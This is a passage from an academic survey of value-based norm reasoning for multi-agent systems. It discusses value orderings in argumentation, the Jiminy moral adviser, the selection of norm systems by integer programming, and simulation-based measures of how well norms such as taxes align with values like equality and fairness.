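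The conflict must be settled when someone assigns the labels. Driving in has one label for safety, which must account for both the patient and the people on the paths. If the ambulance can go at walking pace with a paramedic in front, it endangers hardly anyone and may save a life, so the label should be + and argument B loses its basis. If the only route crosses a crowded playground and the driver must take it at speed, the label is open to dispute. The relevant critical question is whether the action really promotes or demotes the value, and answering it requires facts about paths, speeds and crowds.

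Bench-Capon reaches the usual verdict, expecting the council to waive the ban because keeping the ambulance out would compromise the safety of park users. He doesn't need to rank safety above anything, because in this case the ban works against its own purpose. So values can settle a conflict by showing that one norm serves a more important value, which requires a value ordering, or by showing that one of the norms no longer serves its value at all, which doesn't.

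A designer could instead split the value into the patient's safety and the walkers' safety, and rank the two. That would restore a unique result, but it would make the crew treat one person's safety as more important than another's. Most people would weigh a probable death against a small risk of injury, and the three labels cannot express that difference.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss a problem in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he takes some from Carla's house. Carla is also diabetic, so her life is at stake too. They describe each person by whether they have insulin, have money and are alive, and consider four starting points that differ only in who has money. Both people can survive if Carla has money to replace the insulin or Hal has money to compensate her. If neither has money, Carla will die if Hal survives. The rule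 against taking other people's property and the value of life are the same in all four cases, but who has money changes which outcomes are possible.

### Does the conflict return among the values?

When values conflict, a sceptic can object that ranking them only replaces one choice with another. A designer who could not decide between the ban and the duty to help now has to decide between quiet and life, and "life > quiet" looks much like a handwritten priority between the two norms.

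One reply is that a society has fewer values than norms. Forty norms form 780 pairs that might conflict, while six values form only 15. Values also apply in more situations than norms do, as Atkinson and Wyner (2013) note in *The Value of Values*, a survey of this research.

The saving is smaller than it looks from those numbers. A designer could put all forty norms in one list, as the weights for the vacuum cleaner do, without considering every pair. Ranking six values instead still leaves the designer to work out how each action affects each value. The main benefit comes when somebody adds a forty-first norm, because its priority follows from the existing ordering once the designer has said which value it serves.

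*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) links norms to the legal principles behind them and uses those principles to set priorities between the norms. In its example, an autonomous car has been in an accident, and one norm requires protecting the passenger, Roger, because the law protects citizens' lives. If an automated driver took Roger's place, new norms would classify it as property instead of a life. The reason for putting Roger first would then no longer apply, and nobody would have to rewrite the priority.

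Researchers have not kept their lists of values as stable as this reply requires. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, say that values in the literature seem to be chosen "in a rather ad hoc fashion" for each problem. For example, work on traffic law used progress and safety, while work on choosing how to travel used comfort and speed. If every new problem brings its own values, the designer has to make new rankings each time, and using values saves much less work than promised.

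### Arguing about the ranking

The other reply is that a ranking can itself be debated. Modgil devised extended argumentation frameworks, in which an argument can attack an attack as well as another argument. "Life matters more than quiet" then becomes an argument that people can challenge or defend. It attacks B's attack on A but not B itself, since noise is still a good reason to keep vehicles out. If the crew discover that the bridge on the only path cannot carry an ambulance, that discovery defeats A. Because the ranking did not attack B, the crew can then accept B again, provided nothing else defeats it.

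If someone else argues that quiet matters more than life, the two rankings conflict, and a further argument has to break the tie. Bench-Capon and Modgil try one based on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and shelter up to personal fulfilment. They return to the fable of the ant and the grasshopper to test it. In summer, working protects life, which is a need at the lowest level of the hierarchy, while playing brings a pleasure at the highest level. If people should meet their more basic needs first, life takes priority and both creatures should work.

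Maslow's hierarchy settles less in winter, when the ant's need to feast with its community conflicts with the grasshopper's need to eat. Maslow ordered the needs of a single person, so his hierarchy gives no way to weigh one creature's higher need against another's basic one. Bench-Capon and Modgil turn to justice, which supports refusing the grasshopper food because doing so would punish idleness. Mercy supports giving, however, and they note that people might reasonably put mercy first. Even the summer result depends on accepting that needs matter in the order people pursue them. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, concede that a community of pleasure-seekers might prefer a short and merry life.

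Conflict can return among values, and sometimes among the arguments for ranking them. A hand-written priority has the same weakness, and it also gives people nothing to discuss when they disagree with it. Extended frameworks at least let people find the assumption they reject and say why, though the discussion may not end in agreement.

Extended frameworks can also represent exceptions. Bench-Capon and Modgil use the example of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The amendment gives privacy priority over law enforcement, but allows searches under a warrant. In *Carroll v United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed police to search without a warrant a car suspected of carrying contraband, because the car could have left the area before they obtained one. Later courts allowed some searches even when police had time to get a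 warrant, reasoning that people expect less privacy in a car on a public road. Courts did not extend that reasoning to a car on private land, as in *Coolidge v New Hampshire*, or, at first, to luggage inside a car.

In the model, *Carroll* adds an argument that blocks the Amendment's attack on searching. The Amendment remains in force, and a search that falls under the exception does not violate it. A council could treat the ambulance the same way by recognising an exception for medical emergencies, which would block the ban's attack on driving in. This would permit the crew to enter, but to oblige them to, the exception would also have to attack the argument for staying outside. Acting under an exception differs from deliberately breaking a norm that has none.

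Like Berman and Hafner's account of *Young*, this reconstructs decisions that judges had already made. The Court later dropped the special treatment of luggage, in *California v Acevedo*. Someone can redraw the diagram to match, but a program could not have predicted the change from the old diagram.

### What the labels and rankings leave out

One remaining technical problem is that real value orderings are often partial. A deadlock between unranked values may be the correct result, but a trading program still has to act.

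The standard framework also gives each argument exactly one value, although actions often affect several. A common simplification is to judge an action only by the most important value it affects. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also let a less important value break a tie. In their puzzle, a farmer must ferry his dog, chicken and seeds across a river. At one point, rowing the dog and rowing the seeds would make equal progress, so he takes the dog, because its company also promotes friendship. Researchers have proposed ways to compare whole sets of values, but they have not agreed on how to decide when several lesser values together should outweigh a greater one.

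The labels do not record how much a value is affected. An ambulance coming for a heart attack and one coming for a sprained ankle both get a + for health. If the council ranks health above quiet, both may drive in, because under such a ranking even a small gain in the higher value outweighs any loss in the lower one. Numbers can avoid this, but somebody then has to justify them.

### Jiminy

*The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) takes another approach, in which stakeholders settle moral disagreements by arguing over norms. Jiminy is a moral adviser for an artificial agent. As *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains, an agent may need an answer too quickly to consult people. Jiminy therefore stores a symbolic model of each stakeholder's norms and uses these models to generate arguments on the stakeholders' behalf.

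Jiminy first compares the stakeholders' arguments, because one may already defeat another. If that fails, it combines their norms and knowledge to see whether new arguments emerge. If the dilemma persists, it applies rules that determine which stakeholder takes precedence in the current context.

At the park gate, the stakeholders might be the council and the ambulance service. The council's norms could exempt vehicles on emergency calls from the ban, but the council can't know which vehicles are on one. The ambulance service knows that this vehicle is on a call but doesn't know about the exemption. Together they can conclude that the vehicle may enter, which neither could establish alone. If the council had never written an exemption, Jiminy might need a rule giving the ambulance service precedence in medical emergencies.

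This has advantages over ranking values. The council and the ambulance service don't have to agree on a list of values or rank them, and Jiminy resolves what it can using norms they already hold. It works best when the disagreement arises because each stakeholder knows only part of the relevant facts or rules. When they know the same facts and still disagree, the outcome depends on the precedence rules, which rank stakeholders rather than norms. The program can apply these rules without representing any values. But the designer who put the ambulance service first in emergencies presumably did so because lives matter more than an undisturbed park. Jiminy has no record of that reason, so it can't use it when an emergency arises that the precedence rules don't cover.

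## Choosing which norms to adopt

A regulator can prevent some conflicts between norms before anyone has to deal with them, by adopting norms that fit together, but this is difficult when there are many candidates. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* reports that Madrid's website for citizens' proposals was hosting more than two thousand proposals in 2017. Serramia and colleagues (2018) note that 11 consultations on the French site Parlement et Citoyens had led to 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017.

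Some proposed norms will contradict each other, and others will overlap. The regulator has the resources to enforce only some of them, and it cares about some values more than others. Serramia and colleagues turn the choice of norms, with these constraints and priorities, into a problem that standard optimisation software can solve.

### Norm nets

A norm net is a set of candidate norms together with three relations between them:

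- Two norms are exclusive if a society cannot adopt both.
- Two norms are substitutable if either can do the other's job.
- One norm generalises another if it covers everything the other covers and more.

In the airport example, the regulator has five candidate norms. Free crossing lets all passengers cross the border without doing anything further. Registration requires all passengers to register their passports. The third norm requires a form from all passengers, the fourth from locals only, and the fifth from visitors only.

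The 2017 paper gives reasons for each relation. Free crossing is exclusive with registration and with the form for all, because passengers who must first register or fill in a form cannot cross freely. Registration and the form for all are substitutable, because either lets the authorities monitor who crosses. The form for all generalises the two narrower forms.

A norm system is sound if it is conflict-free and non-redundant. A conflict-free system contains no exclusive pair, and a non-redundant one contains no substitutable pair and no norm alongside one that it generalises. The regulator also may not adopt both narrow forms, since the form for all would have the same effect. Of the 32 possible sets of these five norms, ten meet these conditions, including the empty set.

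"Conflict-free" covers only declared conflicts. This net has no exclusive link between free crossing and the form for locals, so the two together count as sound, and Serramia and colleagues give this pair as an example of a sound system. But a local who must fill in a form cannot simply cross, which is the same reason that free crossing excludes the form for all. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) gives a later version of the example in which free crossing is declared exclusive with every other rule.

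An omission like this is easy to spot among five norms but hard to spot among the 1,411 French proposals, which form 994,755 pairs. The 2018 paper leaves the automatic discovery of relations between norms to future work. A program could at least flag suspicious pairs. If one norm excludes a general rule, it may also exclude the narrower rules under it, but not always. For example, letting visitors cross freely conflicts with requiring a form from everyone, but not with requiring one only from locals. A person or a better program would therefore still have to check each flagged pair.

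### The integer program

A regulator can write the choice as an integer program, which asks for the highest value of a sum subject to constraints, using only whole numbers. Each candidate norm i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the regulator adopts the norm and 0 if not. The main constraints are:

- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair that is exclusive or substitutable, and for every norm paired with one that it generalises. The regulator can adopt at most one norm from each such pair.
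- If a norm directly generalises several others, the regulator cannot adopt all of those others together. For the two narrow forms, this means x₄ + x₅ < 2.
- c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … ≤ b, where cᵢ is the cost of norm i and b is the budget.

The costs of norms can be political and social as well as financial, provided someone can quantify them. Before values are considered, the aim is to represent as many candidate norms as possible at the lowest cost. A general norm represents itself and the norms it generalises, so in the airport example, the "form for all" norm represents three of the five candidates.

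Checking every possible set of norms soon becomes impractical, since forty candidates already form more than a trillion sets. Serramia and colleagues prove that norm selection is NP-hard by showing that it contains the well-known hard problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no line between any two of them. Each point becomes a norm, and each line becomes an exclusive pair. If all the norms count equally and the budget covers all of them, the largest sound norm system is the largest such group of points.

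In practice, good solvers can handle problems of a realistic size. Serramia and colleagues generated 27,000 test problems with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 candidate norms, varying the exclusive pairs, the generalisation links and the budget. On an ordinary desktop computer, the hardest settings took about 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000. Problems with many generalisation links and few exclusive pairs were easiest, because adopting a general norm rules out all the norms it generalises. The size of the budget made little difference.

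### Turning a ranking into scores

To bring in values, the regulator supplies a value ordering, which may be partial, and a number from −1 to 1 for each norm and value. A 1 means that the norm fully promotes the value, −1 that it fully demotes it and 0 that it has no effect. Serramia and colleagues then calculate three scores:

- The score of a value is a random number between 0 and 1, plus the scores of the values ranked immediately below it.
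- The score of a norm is the sum, over all values, of its support for the value multiplied by the value's score.
- The score of a norm system is the sum of its norms' scores.

The program adds the last of these to its objective, alongside representation and cost. The regulator weights the three parts by importance, with the weights adding up to 1.

Suppose the airport's society ranks free movement above safety. Free crossing promotes free movement and demotes safety, while the other four norms do the reverse. With every random number set to 1 for simplicity, safety scores 1 and free movement scores 2. The table shows the scores of the non-empty sound systems if cost doesn't matter.

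| Norm system | Candidates represented | Value score, promotion only | Value score, with demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free crossing | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Registration | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Form for all | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Form for one group | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Free crossing and form for one group | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Registration and form for one group | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The best choice differs in each of the three columns. A regulator who ignores values and wants to represent as many candidates as possible adopts the form for all. One who counts only the values that norms promote adopts free crossing together with a form for either locals or visitors, which is the solution Serramia and colleagues report. But they also state that each norm fully demotes the value it does not promote. When those demotions are counted, the best choice is free crossing alone, which is also more sensible for a society that puts free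 movement first.

The published formula has another error. It divides each candidate's value score by the total for all candidates, to put it on the same scale as representation and cost. In this example the total is −3, and dividing by a negative number reverses the ranking, so the program would choose registration and a form, the worst system in the last column. Dividing by a positive number would fix this.

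Suppose the missing conflict between free crossing and the narrow forms is declared. If only promotion counts, free crossing then ties with registration plus a form for one group, at 2 each. The full method breaks this tie with random numbers. If the number for safety happens to be larger, the program chooses the two safety rules, even though the society ranks free movement first.

Serramia and colleagues introduced the random numbers to avoid ties between sets of values. They acknowledge that chance also decides which of two unranked values gets the higher score. If the regulator calls two values equal, the program orders them at random, with a 50 per cent chance each way. A regulator could therefore run the program twice with the same value preferences and get two different sets of norms.

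Other ways of scoring the same ranking also give different results. *Ethics in norm decision making* (Serramia, 2018), a short paper from the same year, gives each value a score of 1 plus the scores of all the values below it, not just the next one down. Six ranked values then score 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The other formula, with its random numbers again set to 1, gives them 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A norm that promotes only the first value therefore beats one that promotes the third and fourth by 32 to 12 under the first formula, but loses by 6 to 7 under the other. We can't tell from the ranking alone which formula is right, because it contains no information about how much more one value matters than another.

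Serramia and colleagues also timed the solver with values included. They used the hardest type of problem from the earlier experiments, with no generalisation links and one value for every 33 norms. For 5,000 norms, the median time rose from 199 seconds without values to 227 seconds when norms promoted values at random. It was 191 seconds when 80 per cent of the norms promoted the less preferred values, since the solver could discard many of them. The problems were all artificial and included no norms that demote values, so the results are evidence about the solver's speed, not about whether a society would want the norms it chose.

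### Ranking norm systems without scores

By 2020, three of the researchers were criticizing their own scoring method, using a new example with seven border rules: free crossing, showing an identity card, showing a passport, passing a security check, and three rules requiring a customs form, from everyone, from foreigners or from locals. Free crossing promotes free movement and the other six promote safety. The society again ranks free movement first, so free crossing scores 2 and each safety rule scores 1. A set with a passport check, a security check and a form for everyone scores 3 and wins.

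In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe the problem of "mediocre" norms, which do nothing for the most important values but score a little on less important ones. Several mediocre norms can together outscore one good norm. The paper argues that this can happen whenever a method adds up scores, even when it is choosing something other than norms.

The 2020 method compares norm systems using only the ranking of values and a list of which norms promote which values. It uses lex-cel, a procedure from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences into group decisions. Lex-cel ranks norms that promote the top value above those that don't, then breaks ties using the next value down. In the border example, this puts free crossing in the first class and the six safety rules in the second.

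A companion procedure, anti-lex-cel, then ranks whole norm systems. It counts how many norms each system has from the first class and ranks the system with more of them higher. If the counts are tied, it compares the second class, and so on. Free crossing has counts of (1, 0) and the three safety rules have (0, 3), so free crossing ranks higher on the first count, in line with the society's ranking.

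The solver still needs numerical weights, but the program now derives them from the ranking. It gives each of the six safety rules 1 point and free crossing 7, so that free crossing outweighs all the safety rules combined. Serramia and colleagues prove that, with weights built this way, the solver always chooses a system that the ranking puts first. The regulator could also add a cost limit, which the 2020 version leaves out, without changing the ranking.

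This method has the same drawback as the labels in the ambulance case, because a small gain in a higher value outweighs any loss in a lower one. Suppose the lamp market ranks safety above privacy, and one candidate rule improves safety slightly but cannot be adopted alongside five rules that protect privacy well. The method always picks the safety rule over those five, though many regulators would not.

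Counting norms also causes problems within a class. If the society ranks free movement and safety equally, all seven norms fall into one class, and three safety norms outweigh free crossing by 3 to 1. Safety wins only because more of the candidate norms promote it, so anyone could make a value win by splitting one proposal into several. The method also gives a broad norm the same weight as a narrow one that promotes the same value. When safety ranks first, Serramia and colleagues list two best systems, each with the security check, the form for everyone and one of the two identity documents. By their own definitions, four more systems tie with these, because a form for foreigners only, or for locals only, counts as much as a form for everyone.

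Some of the other restrictions are easier to lift. The 2020 method covers only promotion, and *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) extends it to norms that promote or demote a value to different degrees, using labels instead of numbers. Every pair of values must be ranked, though ties are allowed, so a regulator with only a partial ordering must complete it first.

### Where the promotion scores come from

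Both methods take the links between norms and values as given. In the 2018 version, someone has to supply a number for each pair of norm and value, which means 8,466 numbers for 1,411 proposals and six values. The program's answer can be no better than these numbers. A regulator who already knows how well each norm serves each value has most of the information needed to rank the norms by hand, and might reasonably question the need for the program.

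Using values makes it easier to update the choice of norms when priorities change. After an election, the regulator can enter the new government's ranking of values and run the program again without reassessing any norms. The regulator still has to find out what that ranking is, and Serramia's short paper left open how to collect and combine people's preferences.

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, try to give the promotion scores a better basis. They derive a norm's score from judgements about the action it regulates. For a given value, let p be how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and s how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Both run from −1 to 1, with negative numbers for blame, and they may not both be positive or both be negative. The norm's promotion of the value is then:

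- (p − s)/2 if the norm obliges the action
- (s − p)/2 if the norm forbids it
- k(p − s)/2 if the norm permits it, where k is a number from 0 to 1 that the regulator chooses

Dividing by two keeps the result between −1 and 1. A high k favours permissions, while k = 0 leaves them out of the calculation.

In one example, agents walking between two points find rubbish in the way. One candidate norm obliges them to clean up rubbish in their path. For civility, cleaning it up has a value of 0.8 and skipping it is neutral, so the norm promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, cleaning has a value of −0.5 and skipping 0.5, so the norm demotes timeliness by 0.5. The society ranks civility first, giving it a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1, so the norm's total score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all the rubbish in sight scores 0 because it takes much longer, and a permission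 to kick rubbish aside scores −1. The program therefore adopts the first norm.

The definition rules out some incoherent entries, such as a claim that permitting an action and forbidding it both promote the same value. It also saves work, since two judgements about an action are enough to score every norm that regulates it in the same circumstances. But the definition only moves the assumption from norms to actions, because somebody still had to decide that cleaning up is worth 0.8 for civility. If they had chosen 0.4, the norm's total would be −0.1 and the program would reject it.

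A survey can supply such numbers. Serramia and colleagues use answers from the 2017 European Values Study in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic to choose between permitting and prohibiting adoption by same-sex couples, and between permitting and prohibiting divorce, based on two values, religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion in each country is the share of respondents who call religion important, which is 31 per cent in Sweden, 72 per cent in Albania and 22 per cent in the Czech Republic. Everyone else counts towards permissiveness. The judgements for religion come from religious respondents' answers to two questions, whether same-sex couples make equally good parents and whether divorce can be justified. The other respondents' answers supply the judgements for permissiveness.

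The program recommends permitting both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania. The Czech result for adoption is close, since permitting it scores 0.07, compared with 0.56 in Sweden and −0.62 in Albania.

Serramia and colleagues offer the study as an illustration, and it shows that the whole procedure can be run on real data. But the values have almost no effect on the result. The study weights the average answers of religious and non-religious people by each group's share of the sample, which gives roughly the average answer of everyone. It also treats skipping an action as the exact opposite of performing it and counts permissions in full, so the score for permitting an action is that same average. A regulator could have reached the same recommendations from the two survey questions, without asking anyone about religion. A stronger test would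 take the ranking of values from one source and the judgements of actions from another.

The 2023 method also goes back to adding up scores, so several mediocre norms can again outscore a good one. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the approach is "inherently utilitarian" and that it may not be possible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. Adding scores also assumes that a norm's contribution doesn't depend on which other norms are in force. In the lamp market, identity checks and deposits both deter fraud, so once the operator has adopted one, the other may add little. The substitutable relation covers only the extreme case, in which the second norm adds nothing.

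The definition also leaves out what happens after the regulator adopts a norm. A norm's promotion score depends only on whether it obliges, permits or forbids an action and on how people judge that action. A shipping deadline that every seller ignores therefore scores the same as one that every seller meets. To tell the two deadlines apart, a regulator has to look at the states the market reaches under each. Sierra and colleagues measure how well a norm serves a value in this way.

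## Calculating how well a norm serves a value

### Values as preferences between states

The method of Sierra and colleagues starts with a preference function for each agent and each value. Pref(s, s′) measures, from −1 to 1, how much the agent prefers state s′ to state s by the standard of that value. It is positive if s′ is better, negative if s′ is worse and 0 if they are equally good. The function should depend only on properties relevant to the value. For equality between women and men, these might include equal salaries and equal parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between 40,000 and 50,000 euros. Sierra and colleagues leave for later work the general problem of turning such properties into numbers.

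A norm changes the state that an action leads to, as the income tax did in their earlier example. A designer can therefore add the norm to a model of the society, let the agents act, and check after each step whether things have become better or worse. The degree of alignment is the average of these changes:

> Algn(n, v) = 1/(K·l) × Σₚ Σ_d Prefᵥ(p[d − 1], p[d])

- n is the norm and v is the value.
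- p is a path through the world with norm n in force. It is a sequence of steps, each starting in the state where the previous one ended.
- K is the number of paths in the sample, and l is the number of steps in each path.
- d counts the steps from 1 to l, so p[d − 1] and p[d] are the states before and after step d.
- Prefᵥ is the preference function of one agent for value v.

The full definition averages over every possible path. There are usually too many paths to evaluate, so a program averages over a random sample. To compare two norms, the program subtracts one norm's score from the other's. Each score is based on a single agent's preferences, though a designer can combine the preferences of several agents, or preferences for several values, before averaging.

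### A taxed prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues test the formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players, α and β. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The state is the pair (x, y) of the players' accumulated gains. There are three possible norms:

- With no tax, players keep everything.
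- An incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. Players keep 3, 3 and 4.
- A one-third tax leaves players with 2, 4 and 6.

The tax money leaves the game. To measure inequality, let I = |x − y| / max(x, y), which is 0 when the players have equal totals and 1 when one of them has everything. A player who values equality prefers states with a lower I, and the strength of that preference is how much lower I is in the preferred state.

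Suppose both players cooperate in the first round and α alone defects in the second.

| Norm | After round 1 | After round 2 | Inequality after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | (6, 6) | (15, 6) | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Incremental tax | (3, 3) | (7, 3) | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| One-third tax | (4, 4) | (10, 4) | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Inequality does not change in the first round and rises in the second. With no tax, the average change in preference over the two steps is (0 − 0.60)/2 = −0.30. The average is also −0.30 with the one-third tax and about −0.29 with the incremental tax.

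The one-third tax does not change I because it multiplies both players' totals by two-thirds, which leaves the ratio of the gap between them to the larger total the same. A formula based on the absolute gap would show an improvement, since the gap in money falls from 9 to 6. The incremental tax lowers I because it takes more than half of a gain of 9 but only half of a gain of 6.

### Four formulas for "equality"

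People understand equality in different ways, so Sierra and colleagues try four formulas for it. Let I and I′ be the inequality before and after a round. If α's total goes from x to x′ in the round, let a = (x′ − x)/x′, which is α's gain as a share of its new total, and let b be the same share for β. The last column gives each formula's score for α's defection in the untaxed game above, where I = 0, I′ = 0.6, a = 0.6 and b = 0.

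| What α is supposed to prefer | Formula | Score for the defection |
|---|---|---|
| More equal totals | I − I′ | −0.60 |
| More equal totals, if α's own gain is not lower | (1 − I′) × a | 0.24 |
| A higher gain for α, if equality is not lower | (a − b)/2 | 0.30 |
| A higher gain for α, whatever happens to equality | a | 0.60 |

Three of the four formulas count the defection as an improvement, although it took the players from perfect equality to a state where one has two and a half times as much as the other. That is reasonable for the last formula, which ignores equality by design, but then it is hard to see why it counts as a formula for equality. The third formula is described as rewarding α's gain only if equality is not lower, but it rewards α for growing faster than β, even when that creates inequality.

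In the experiment, a program sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds for each set-up. In most set-ups, one player always cooperated or always defected while the other chose at random. With the first formula, the incremental tax always ranked first, and no tax and the one-third tax tied. With the second and third, all three norms tied unless β always defected, in which case the incremental tax ranked first. With the last formula, the ranking depended on the players' behaviour. If α always cooperated, no tax ranked first, then the one-third tax, then the incremental tax. If β always cooperated, all three tied.

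A designer who wants the norm that best serves equality gets different answers from different formulas, so someone has to decide which formula expresses the value.

Some of the published rankings don't follow from the formulas. All four formulas use only ratios, so if both players start with nothing, the one-third tax should tie with no tax in every set-up. If α always cooperates, the incremental tax halves α's total, so the last formula should rank all three norms equally. The published order instead follows the amount α keeps from a round of mutual cooperation, which is 6 with no tax, 4 with the one-third tax and 3 with the incremental tax. This may be because the players in the program started with some money, which would make larger gains count for more. Otherwise, the formulas would have to divide zero by zero in the first round.

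Sierra and colleagues report that all three norms tie under every formula when both players choose at random, because random play leads to an egalitarian society. The players are equal on average, since each is equally likely to be ahead, but in most individual games one of them finishes ahead. After ten rounds of random play starting from zero, the average inequality is about 0.28 with no tax and 0.23 with the incremental tax, so the first formula should rank the incremental tax first here too.

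### What the average leaves out

With the first formula, most of the steps have no effect on the score. Each round contributes the inequality before it minus the inequality after it, so the terms cancel:

> (I₀ − I₁) + (I₁ − I₂) + … + (I₉ − I₁₀) = I₀ − I₁₀

The score depends only on the starting and final states. Suppose β defects against a cooperating α for five untaxed rounds, then they swap roles for five more. Halfway through, β has 45 and α has nothing, but both finish with 45, so the game scores 0. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation also score 0, even though the players were equal throughout.

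The last formula does depend on the route. A player who gains 9 and then nothing scores 1 in total, while one who gains 3 and then 6 scores 1 + 6/9 = 1.67, although both finish with 9. There is no obvious reason to prefer the second route.

The score also depends on where the society starts. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies nearly the same formula to a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. The norm "always drive slow" keeps the car safe but scores 0 for safety because nothing changes. The norm "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The safer norm scores higher, but 0 is an odd score for a norm that prevents every accident. The game has the same problem. Its players start out equal, so no tax can score above 0 on the first formula, and Sierra and colleagues read negative scores as misalignment. Comparing a norm's score with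 the score for having no norm is therefore safer than interpreting the sign of the score alone.

The formula also gives every step the same weight, however likely it is. Barez and Torr give slow driving a 0.9 probability of keeping the car safe, but their calculation ignores the other 0.1. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that treating all steps as equally likely is unrealistic. They suggest that a designer could give more weight to likely paths or to states in the distant future, or account for how much preferences fluctuate along the way.

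Random play is a more serious limitation, because norms are supposed to influence what agents choose. Under the incremental tax, a player still does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and two cooperators keep 3 each, the same as two defectors. Players who had learned to cooperate over many rounds would therefore lose their reason to continue. If both switched to defecting, they would produce a total of 6 per round instead of 12, but the first formula would not reflect this drop because their totals would still be equal. An experiment with random players cannot show whether the tax would lead players to stop cooperating.

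### Searching for norms that serve a value

Once a program can score a norm, it can also start from a value and find norms that serve it. Designing norms automatically is called norm synthesis, and researchers were working on it before they considered values. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) describes IRON, a system that monitors a running society. When agents conflict, IRON creates a restriction that would have prevented the conflict, adds it to the norms in force and merges it with similar ones where possible. The general problem is hard. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reports that finding even a single conditional norm that correctly classifies recorded behaviour is NP-complete.

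Serramia and colleagues select from a list of finished norms. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, instead fix the form of each norm and use values to guide the search for its numbers, such as a tax rate or the size of a fine. They also change how they measure alignment, scoring only the final state and taking the view of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, instead of combining individual agents' preferences.

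Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, set out the revised definition in more detail. A function fᵥ gives each state a score from −1 to 1 for value v. The alignment of a norm system N is the expected score of the state that the society reaches under it:

> Algn(N, v) = E[fᵥ(final state under N)]

For the inequality formula above, scoring only the final state loses nothing, because the intermediate steps cancel. But the score measures how good the result is instead of how much has changed, so a norm that keeps a safe society safe can now score close to 1.

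Their test case is a simulated society of 200 agents, each starting with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. A tax authority collects a share of each agent's wealth, invests the money at a return of 5 per cent and pays it all back. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. Four norms govern the system:

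- The collection norm sets a tax rate for each group.
- The redistribution norm sets the share of the fund that each group receives, which its members divide equally.
- The detection norm sets the chance of catching an evader in any round, up to 50 per cent.
- The fine sets the extra share of wealth that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

Montes and Sierra measure equality as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. They measure fairness as 2P − 1, where P is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group. To score equality and fairness together, they multiply the two scores, with a correction so that two negative scores don't give a positive result.

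A genetic algorithm then searches for good settings. It keeps 100 candidate norm systems and scores each by running 500 simulations of ten rounds. It selects pairs of high-scoring candidates, mixes their numbers to produce new ones, and repeats. A fourth search maximizes the lower of a system's equality and fairness scores. The table lists rates and shares from the poorest group to the richest.

| | Equality | Fairness | Combined aim | Highest lower score |
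|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of being caught (%) | 44 | 45 | 31 | 45 |
| Fine (%) | 61 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

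The equality score of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of about 0.025, down from 0.33 at the start. The fairness score of 0.93 means that about 96 per cent of evaders finished in the poorest group. The search stops once a candidate scores above 0.9, so better systems may exist, although Montes and Sierra call these optimal. The system for the combined aim scored 0.66 on that aim.

The fairness system produces the outcome its formula rewards. It taxes the richer groups heavily, because undetected evaders tend to rise into them, and sends much of the money to the middle. The poorest group pays almost no tax but receives only 2 per cent of the fund, so neither the evaders who fall into it nor the honest agents in it have much chance of getting out. The group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the poorest agents have done nothing wrong. Montes and Sierra note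 that this system impoverishes many law-abiding agents, but the fairness score does not take them into account.

Nobody in this society reacts to the norms. Evaders keep trying to evade even though they have a 45 per cent chance in each round of losing most of what they own. If the fine led all ten evaders to pay, they would probably end up spread across the groups like everyone else, and the formula would penalise the tax system for deterring evasion, with the fairness score falling to about −0.6.

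The method allows for agents that make decisions, and Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how those agents reason. Montes describes a later approach that takes this into account. It expresses norms as if-then rules with priorities, builds a game from them and uses game theory to predict what the players will do. It then evaluates the predicted outcome against values, which game theory alone cannot do. The prediction still assumes that agents pursue financial rewards.

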